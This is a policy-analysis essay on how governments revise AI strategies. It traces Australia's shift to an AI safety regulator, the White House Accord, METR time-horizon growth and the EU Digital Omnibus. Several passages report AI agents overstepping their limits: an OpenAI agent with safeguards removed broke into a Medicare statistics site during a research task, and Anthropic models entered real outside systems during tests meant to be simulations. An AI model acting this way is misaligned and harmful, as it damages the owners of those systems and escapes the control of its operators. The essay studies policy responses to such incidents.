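The Liberal–National government's 2021 plan for Australia had about A$124 million in funding and made responsible AI one of its four aims. To protect against harm, it relied on eight voluntary ethics principles from 2019. Labor won the 2022 election and took a firmer approach. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for the most general models. Developers would have had to test their systems, manage risks throughout each system's life, keep records and pass a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the rules. The government was still deciding whether to amend existing laws one by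 one, pass a framework law or write a single AI act.

After Labor won again in May 2025, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replaced Husic. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had worked out where existing laws fell short. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left them out. Under the plan, regulators would use existing laws to deal with AI in their own sectors. A new AI Safety Institute, with about A$30 million, would test models and advise regulators. The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation.

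This arguably counts as learning. An independent body had warned that writing new rules before finding the gaps in the old ones might be a mistake, and the government acted on its advice. But the reviews officials cite in the plan covered consumer protection, healthcare and medical devices, not whether Australian law could deal with an advanced model that broke into a computer system by itself. The plan also doesn't specify what kind of evidence would make the government intervene.

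People who worked on cybersecurity were more worried. In *Horizon 2* (2025), an August submission to the home affairs department, the Australian charity Good Ancestors urged the government to address AI risks in its cybersecurity strategy. Officials later issued an advisory on the most advanced models under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the security rules for federal agencies. They expected a "vulnerability storm" because such models make it faster to exploit old systems and known weaknesses. The next phase of the cybersecurity strategy followed on 11 June 2026. Ministers pointed to rapid jumps in AI capability in the announcement, the Australian Government's *Securing our future* (2026). Home affairs minister Tony Burke's version of the release, *Securing Our Future*, puts the new funding at A$89.3 million over four years.

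### The Medicare breach

Eight days later, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to OpenAI, the agent read some program files and settings and created a small test file, but there was no sign that it had reached patients' records.

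OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs. It told the Australian authorities on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, which the government had created to warn it about such things, heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

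The government was already planning AI laws, but for different reasons. In July, Albanese promised rules on copyright and on data centres' use of power and water (The Jakarta Post, *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI*, 2026). He also set up an Office of AI to coordinate policy, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's note on the speech, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). On 26 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, he and the state premiers agreed on the outline of the laws. Their communiqué, *Meeting of National Cabinet* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), gives early 2027 as the date for legislation. It covers energy, water, land and training, but contains no duties for the companies that build advanced models.

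The government first responded to the breach in late September, when it told departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Then, on 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator for AI safety. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies with the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls from development to deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so a body that the plan had created to advise regulators would gain a formal role in enforcing rules less than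 a year later.

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September. Some are cautious. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a blog about AI incidents, is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. Another suggests a new offence for a company that builds a harmful model and doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

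### Did Australia learn from it?

The duty to notify meets the test for learning. Before it announced the decision, the government had evidence that OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Canberra, and the duty addresses that shortcoming. If a law had given OpenAI three days from 12 August to report the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. This is instrumental learning in May's terms and second-order learning in Hall's, because the government kept its goal of safety but switched its tool from existing laws to a dedicated one.

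A notification duty could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, or the nine days the government took to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. The review has chapters on how agencies escalate incidents and share information, which is encouraging, but Services Australia helped to conduct it. The defence minister said on 10 November that the review had found "really good cybersecurity protections".

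This incident gives weaker support to independent evaluation, because the agent was an internal version and a check on the model OpenAI sells to customers might not have caught the problem. The proposed controls on development address this better, although it is unclear how an Australian regulator would inspect training runs in another country. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing and how the government would know they were competent.

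Evaluation and testing were also already among Husic's ten guardrails in 2024, but a duty to notify the government of incidents was not. The November announcement therefore added a new lesson to an old proposal. This fits Kingdon's account of policymaking well, with the breach as the opening for policy change. The breach was not very harmful, and Albanese called its direct implications minor, but it mattered because a predicted risk had now occurred.

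Press reports disagree about how much the breach changed. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a response to it. Information Age wrote that the breach gave Labor "more fuel" for safety legislation, and *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) also describes a push that had already begun. *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues) gives this some support, since it shows ministers planning for consumer safety before they knew of the breach. But consumer safety is separate from controls on the most advanced models, and the public record from July and August contains nothing about such controls. The breach probably led to the safety provisions in the 2027 law, though the law itself probably had other causes.

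### The White House Accord

The Medicare breach was one of several. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links worldwide unease about advanced AI to a string of hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during tests meant to be simulations.

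On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Its voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Accord is an agreement with companies and doesn't replace the 2025 Action Plan, so it is not a new national AI strategy.

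The signatories added dates on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses the dates faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

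The timing suggests that the incidents led to the Accord. The president who had revoked Biden's reporting duties in January 2025 accepted outside audits 20 months later, after a summer of break-ins. The Accord's contents also partly fit this explanation. The break-ins happened while companies were testing or training their own models, so a government check before release would come too late. Putting monitors and auditors inside the companies therefore makes sense.

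The Accord has other plausible causes. Large companies already check their financial accounts with controls, internal and external audits and a supervising board, so the drafters could have arrived at this design without studying any break-ins. Public pressure may also have played a part. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need for public confidence in AI, and congressional elections were five weeks away. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. The incidents probably worried voters and so added to this pressure, in which case they caused the Accord indirectly. The Medicare breach is very unlikely to have shaped the text, because it became public only days before the signing.

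It is still undecided whether the Accord meets the test for learning. Settling this would take a document from before 29 September in which officials linked a specific failure at the companies to a specific commitment, and none has turned up yet. Incidents are the most likely reason for the Accord's date.

### Incidents or forecasts

One interpretation of these events is that governments respond much more to incidents than to forecasts. Australia dropped the guardrails despite forecasts in its own minister's proposal, a charity's submission and an advisory to its own agencies. It then promised a regulator two months after an email about a breach that had done little direct damage. The American government dropped reporting requirements based on forecasts, but accepted auditors after break-ins. This should worry anyone who fears that the first serious AI accident could be a very large one.

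The other interpretation is that governments do learn about risk but record it outside their AI strategies. Ministers write strategies to persuade people that AI is an opportunity, so a strategy is a poor place to admit danger. On this view, the evidence of this learning is in the safety institutes, the Bletchley declaration, Australia's cybersecurity strategy and the EU's AI Act. The EU agreed the Act's rules for the most powerful models before the break-ins of 2026. The five governments in the table had no body that could test advanced models, and about three years later they had five. Canada's parliament never passed an AI act, but its government opened an institute.

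The first interpretation explains the timing of binding duties better, and the second explains the institutes better. Forecasts have mostly led governments to set up bodies that study and advise, which cost little and upset few companies. Incidents made it politically easier to impose duties. The main exceptions to this pattern are the EU's law and the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order.

Some evidence fits neither interpretation. In the 2025 Action Plan, Trump's officials required laboratories with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They based this rule on a forecast, since no AI system was known to have helped anyone make a biological weapon. Similarly, the Canadian government promised in its strategy to work with AI companies to protect critical systems from cyber threats. It made that promise 15 days before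 OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare site.

Drafts of Australia's 2027 law would help show whether the breach led the government to impose duties on AI developers. If officials had written those duties into the drafting instructions before 10 September 2026, the breach only sped up a decision they had reached from earlier evidence. The documents the government gave parliament cover its handling of the breach but not its plans for the law. Cabinet papers from 2025 could show whether ministers dropped the guardrails because they doubted the risk or because they feared losing investment.

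Countries that had no such breach also provide evidence. Officials in Britain, Canada and Singapore can read the same reports as Australian officials. If, in the next year or two, they require companies to report AI incidents, they will have learned from another country's experience, as Rose would want, provided they check that the duty would work at home. If the only governments to act are those that have had an embarrassing breach themselves, then having a breach matters more than the information it provides.

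Spending after the headlines stop would also help show whether a government changed its beliefs about risk. If it did, it should keep paying for testers and inspectors even when no company has been in the news for a year. The Accord will be an early test, because its first deadlines fall after the congressional elections and, according to Open Magazine, the White House is considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

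## Whether strategies can be revised as fast as AI changes

Australia's National AI Plan was 11 months old when Albanese announced a regulator that the plan had not included. The plan was not careless, but AI agents had changed faster than its drafters expected. The revision lag, a rough measure of this problem, is the time between an event that changes what AI can do and the next national strategy that accounts for it.

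### From months to doublings

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Singapore published its next strategy about 12 months later, Britain after 25 months, the United States after 32, Australia after 36 and Canada after 42. Most of the other governments in the table of generations fall within this range, including France and Egypt at about 26 months, the European Union at 28 and Japan at 37.

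The American figure excludes the research plan that Biden's officials updated in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Excluding it seems right because the plan covers only federal research. Counting it would put the United States first.

A lag in months doesn't show how much AI changed in the meantime. The best-known measure of that change comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each model on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks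 a model can do, not how long the model works on them.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over a lag of *L* months. With a doubling time of seven months, Singapore's 12-month lag contains 1.7 doublings, so the tasks AI could complete became about 3.3 times as long before Singapore had a new strategy.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, *d*. Seven months is METR's original estimate for the whole period since 2019, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still uses it. But progress has been faster since 2023. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it put the doubling time for recent models at about 4.3 months. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 gives a value in between. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. METR gives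 about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is 5.1 doublings in just under 29 months, or one every 5.6 months.

| Government | Lag in months | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 5.6 | Growth if *d* = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 12 | 3.3 times | 4.4 times | 6.9 times |
| United Kingdom | 25 | 12 times | 22 times | 56 times |
| United States | 32 | 24 times | 53 times | 170 times |
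| Australia | 36 | 35 times | 86 times | 330 times |
| Canada | 42 | 64 times | 180 times | 870 times |

The figures in the seven-month column are probably too low for these years. If GPT-4's four-minute horizon had doubled every seven months, GPT-5's would have been about 70 minutes, half of what METR measured.

Small errors in *d* make a large difference over long lags, because the lag is in the exponent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent however the human task times were treated. Even so, changing a doubling time of 4.3 months by a tenth in either direction puts Canada's factor anywhere from about 470 to 1,850. The number of doublings is a safer comparison, because Canada's lag contained three and a half times as many as Singapore's whatever the doubling time.

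### What the calculation leaves out

The same proportional increase in task length can mean a small or a large increase in difficulty. METR's standard method assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, instead estimated the shape of the curve from the data. Their curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a model that can do tasks of a few minutes is close to being able to do tasks of half an hour. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was in the easy range, so the British factor in particular overstates how much harder the tasks had become. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

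The longest lags also extend beyond what METR can measure well. In May 2026, the month before Canada's strategy came out, METR warned that its set of tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update, describes these capabilities as both fast-growing and harder to measure.

A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make the internal figure about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June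 and October than the forecasts implied.

METR concedes part of this, since it found that models do substantially worse when people grade their work as a whole than when automatic tests do. Naam's ratios are less certain than the direction of his argument, because they compare real work with an estimate converted from a different index, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The measure a government should use depends on the policy. A ministry that wants small firms to adopt AI should probably judge AI by its performance on messy real-world work. The faster trend is more relevant to cybersecurity, because breaking into a computer system is closer to a benchmark task, with a clear test of success.

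The length of the tasks an AI can do doesn't measure its risk. AI tools that make fake nude pictures of real people do a short, easy task, yet governments were late in dealing with them. An agent that can do long tasks may be fairly safe behind good controls, but without them the same agent can get into a Medicare website.

The lags also depend on the starting event. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. Measured from that release, the lag is four months for Britain, 10 for the United States, 15 for Australia, 20 for Singapore (counting its 2026 update) and 21 for Canada. Britain comes first because Clifford happened to be writing at the time, and Singapore falls from first place to fourth.

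Luck plays a large part because the lag depends on when in a government's revision cycle an event falls. If events come at random, a government that revises every four years will wait two years on average, and one that revises every year will wait six months. At a doubling time of 5.6 months, the tasks AI can complete become about 20 times longer in two years and about twice as long in six months.

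A faster revision also doesn't show that a government learned more. Singapore's 2023 strategy was the quickest of the five and offered little evidence that officials had learned from their own programmes, while Canada's was the slowest and offered the most. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. Officials can see within weeks that a new model is better than the last one, but they need years to find out whether a research programme or an adoption scheme worked.

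### Yearly plans, short plans and one long plan

Japan's government has tried hardest to revise quickly. It published AI strategies in 2019, 2021 and 2022, then nothing under that name for more than three and a half years, during which ChatGPT was released. Despite the early revisions, its lag was longer than Australia's. Meanwhile, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023.

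Japan's parliament then passed an AI promotion law in May 2025 that requires the government to adopt a basic plan. The Cabinet approved the first, the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December. It approved the second, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), less than seven months later, on 14 July 2026. In this plan, Japan's fifth generation of national AI strategy, the Cabinet commits to review and revise the plan "as needed, in principle annually", which is weaker than a firm commitment to yearly revision. The official English summary, *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026), omits the qualification and refers to yearly updates "for the foreseeable future".

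Japan's Cabinet justifies the quick revision by the spread of AI agents, but the government was already planning in December 2025 to add a more detailed road map and an investment target by the following summer, according to BABL AI's *Japan Adopts First National AI Plan to Boost Development and Public Trust*. Because the revision cycle was fixed, officials didn't have to persuade ministers to reopen the plan when the technology changed.

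Japan's second plan keeps the four headings of the first, on using AI, developing it, governing it and adapting society to it, but shifts the emphasis towards agents, robots and AI built for particular industries. The government also admits that Japan's gap with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. Evidence supports this, but it can't show how well the first plan worked, because the Cabinet adopted that plan only eight days before 2025 ended. Revising after seven months lets a government respond to new technology, but it leaves hardly any time to learn from the results of its own policies.

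Estonia's government writes short AI plans with end dates. They have covered 2019–2021, 2022–2023 and 2024–2026, so a new plan follows any development in AI within about three years, and the average delay should be half that or less. The third plan began 13 months after ChatGPT's release, almost as soon as Singapore's second strategy, because the previous plan was expiring anyway. An end date makes ministers decide whether to continue, since a plan lapses if nobody renews it, but it doesn't require anyone to evaluate the old plan first.

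China's government, by contrast, has kept the goals of its 2017 plan and changed course through other documents. The plan called for China to be level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. For the same three dates, it set targets for the core AI industry to be worth 150 billion, 400 billion and a trillion yuan. Officials issued binding rules on generative AI in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, which aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

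In Hall's terms, the Chinese government keeps its goals fixed and changes its tools. Companies and local officials can plan around a goal that lasts 13 years. But the government never has to publish a replacement and explain what was wrong with the original, so outsiders see new instructions without the reasons for them. A ruling party that faces no elections can keep a goal for 13 years more easily than most governments.

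Governments have often acted on AI between strategies. The British government announced its AI taskforce within five months of ChatGPT's release, Canada introduced a voluntary code for developers after 10 months, and Biden signed his executive order after 11. The time between strategies therefore exaggerates how slowly these governments responded. But these quick measures were also the easiest to ignore or undo. Canada's code applies only to those who sign it, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months.

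### Planned adaptation

Regulators of other risky technologies have faced the same problem for decades. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) surveyed American environmental, health and safety rules to see how often agencies updated them as knowledge improved. They found five programmes that did so routinely, including ones on air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety. Under what they called planned adaptation, an agency revises its rules when relevant new knowledge appears and also takes steps to produce that knowledge. They found the practice rare, and IRGC's *A short introduction to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) quotes their view that it "deserves more attention".

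American air quality limits show how regular review works. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review them every five years. Staff collect the new studies, an independent committee of scientists comments, and the head of the agency decides whether to change the limit. The annual limit for fine particles fell from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012, stayed there after a review in 2020, and fell to 9 in 2024. The agency has often missed its deadlines, and campaigners have sued to enforce them. The process is slow and subject to politics, but every decision comes with published evidence that critics can use to challenge it.

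Planned adaptation of a national AI strategy would have four parts. The government would schedule a review in advance. Certain events or measurements would trigger an earlier review. Sunset clauses would end programmes unless somebody decided to continue them. An organisation, preferably one that doesn't run the programmes, would have to collect the evidence.

| Part | Revised strategies that have it | Record so far |
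|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Japan's basic plans (yearly, in principle); the American research plan (at least every three years, by law) | Japan revised after seven months; the Biden administration updated on time in 2023 |
| Trigger | None with a defined threshold; Australia's 2025 plan comes nearest | Albanese promised a regulator after the Medicare breach |
| Sunset clause | Estonia's plans, which have end dates | A new plan has followed each expired one |
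| Body that collects evidence | Japan's second basic plan; safety institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States | The institutes test AI models, not government programmes |

Japan's plan comes closest to the full design. The prime minister chairs a headquarters that includes the whole Cabinet and must set benchmarks and monitor progress, and an expert panel advises on revisions. The government also promises a mechanism for using the AI Safety Institute's test results to change rules, guidelines and ministries' own practices. Most governments with such an institute have no set process for this. Japan's plan is too new to show whether its approach works, and the panel reviewing the plan also advises the headquarters responsible for it.

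Governments have a poor record of keeping promises to review their strategies regularly. Hungary skipped reviews and Britain missed yearly updates, and neither faced a penalty. The American research plan was reviewed more regularly, perhaps because Congress wrote the interval into law.

Triggers are the most obvious omission, and Australia's open-ended promise to intervene if necessary is no substitute. A usable trigger would be more specific. For example, if the safety institute found that a publicly available model could break into a typical government system without help, ministers would have to report to parliament within 90 days on whether the law is adequate. They could still decide to do nothing, but they would have to say why. Under such a rule, Australia's officials might have debated duties on developers before the breach.

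The threshold is hard to choose because if it were too low, every new model would cross it and ministers would learn to ignore it, and if it were too high, governments would repeat the mistake of waiting for an accident. It also has to fall within the range the test can measure, and METR has had difficulties above 16 hours.

### The Digital Omnibus: adaptation or retreat?

It can be hard to tell whether a government is adapting or giving up, even when everyone agrees on the facts. The best example is a law, the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties start in stages, and the strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, and the resulting Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI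 Act*.

That was six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. The Omnibus delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. Changing the timetable alone took the EU eight months.

The argument for calling this adaptation is that nobody was ready. The law firm CMS cites late technical standards and guidance, and national authorities that were slow to get started. The trade site Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026. Companies would have had to meet their duties without the standards that explain how, and many countries had not fully set up their regulators. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), published by an association that represents technology companies, argues that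 small firms would have had the most trouble. The rest of the law mostly survived. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, stresses that the Act keeps its structure and risk-based approach, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the change as a broad pause.

Critics saw the changes to the high-risk rules as a retreat. More than 40 civil society organisations signed an open letter against them, according to the website Shadow AI Watch. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected that a delay creates "a loophole" because the Act's duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market, Agent Liability EU reports.

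If a company had planned to start selling a new recruitment system in March 2027, the duties would have applied from the first day of sale under the old timetable. Under the new one, the system would go on sale nine months before the deadline, so the duties would apply only if the company later made significant changes to its design. Without such changes, private employers could use it for years without the duties applying. Every system launched during the 16-month delay could be permanently exempt in this way.

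The postponement meets the test for learning fairly well, because lawmakers named a shortcoming, had evidence of it beforehand and chose a remedy that matches it. In Hall's terms it is a first-order change, since they changed the dates but kept the duties. But the evidence was about how ready governments were, not about whether high-risk systems had turned out safer than expected. Governments were also to blame for much of their unreadiness, and giving them more time when they are late leaves them little reason to meet future deadlines.

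Lagodinsky's objection still holds. Missing standards are a good reason to start the duties later, but not to exempt systems sold in the meantime for good. If lawmakers had only wanted time to prepare, they could have brought those systems under the rules in December 2027, so the exemption looks more like a retreat. But the same regulation also tightened the rules by banning, from December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of real people.

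The Commission also originally proposed that the high-risk duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with the later dates as a limit. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates. The Commission's approach would have tied the duties to the reason for the delay, but companies would not have known when to be ready.

### What frequent revision costs

*Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, the report of a 2016 conference, treats the effect of changing rules on the people who have to follow them as one of two main problems, alongside keeping up with technology. Under the Omnibus, a company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little over a competitor that waited, so both have less reason to prepare early for December 2027. The chair of the European committee on AI standards also warned that deeper changes to the high-risk rules would invalidate some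 of its work of the past few years. Revising the rules quickly can therefore further delay the standards, whose lateness was the reason for the revision.

Public funding has the same problem. Researchers and computing centres need funding for longer than a year, and a three-year doctorate would span three or four of Japan's annual plans. Good researchers are hard to recruit if their funding might lapse at the next summit. Such commitments change easily. Britain shelved a supercomputer and later revived it, and France shortened the funding for its university AI clusters.

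Frequent revision also makes promises easier to abandon. A minister who sets a target for 2034 and expects to rewrite the strategy every year can quietly drop the target in year three, leaving evaluators with nothing stable to measure against. The French phases already had the weakness that strategies were replaced before they could show results, and a yearly cycle would make it worse unless the benchmarks stayed the same across editions.

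Governments could revise different parts of a strategy at different speeds. They could change settings, such as the size of a grant, every year, policy tools about every three years after an evaluation, and goals only rarely. Several already do something like this. Japan kept its four headings, Singapore kept its ten enablers, and the French government moved money to generative AI within a continuing programme. Long research grants could continue while funding for chips, which become outdated quickly, was reviewed each year.

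Keeping goals stable between scheduled revisions works well for ordinary progress in AI, but less well for surprises, which may be a reason to change a goal. Canada's shift from research to adoption and Australia's shift to regulating developers would both have had to wait or break the schedule. Stable goals can also make it easier for a failing programme to avoid scrutiny.

Safeguards are the hardest case. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises governments to introduce safeguards before harms become widespread and also to let their rules evolve with the technology. Governments can do both only if they can tighten rules based on forecasts and loosen them based on evidence. So far it is easier to find governments loosening rules based on forecasts and waiting for evidence before tightening them, as the fate of Biden's reporting duties and Australia's guardrails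 shows. A scheduled review would help only if it gave equal weight to evidence for tightening and for loosening rules, and companies that profit from looser rules have more reason to take part than people who have not yet been harmed.
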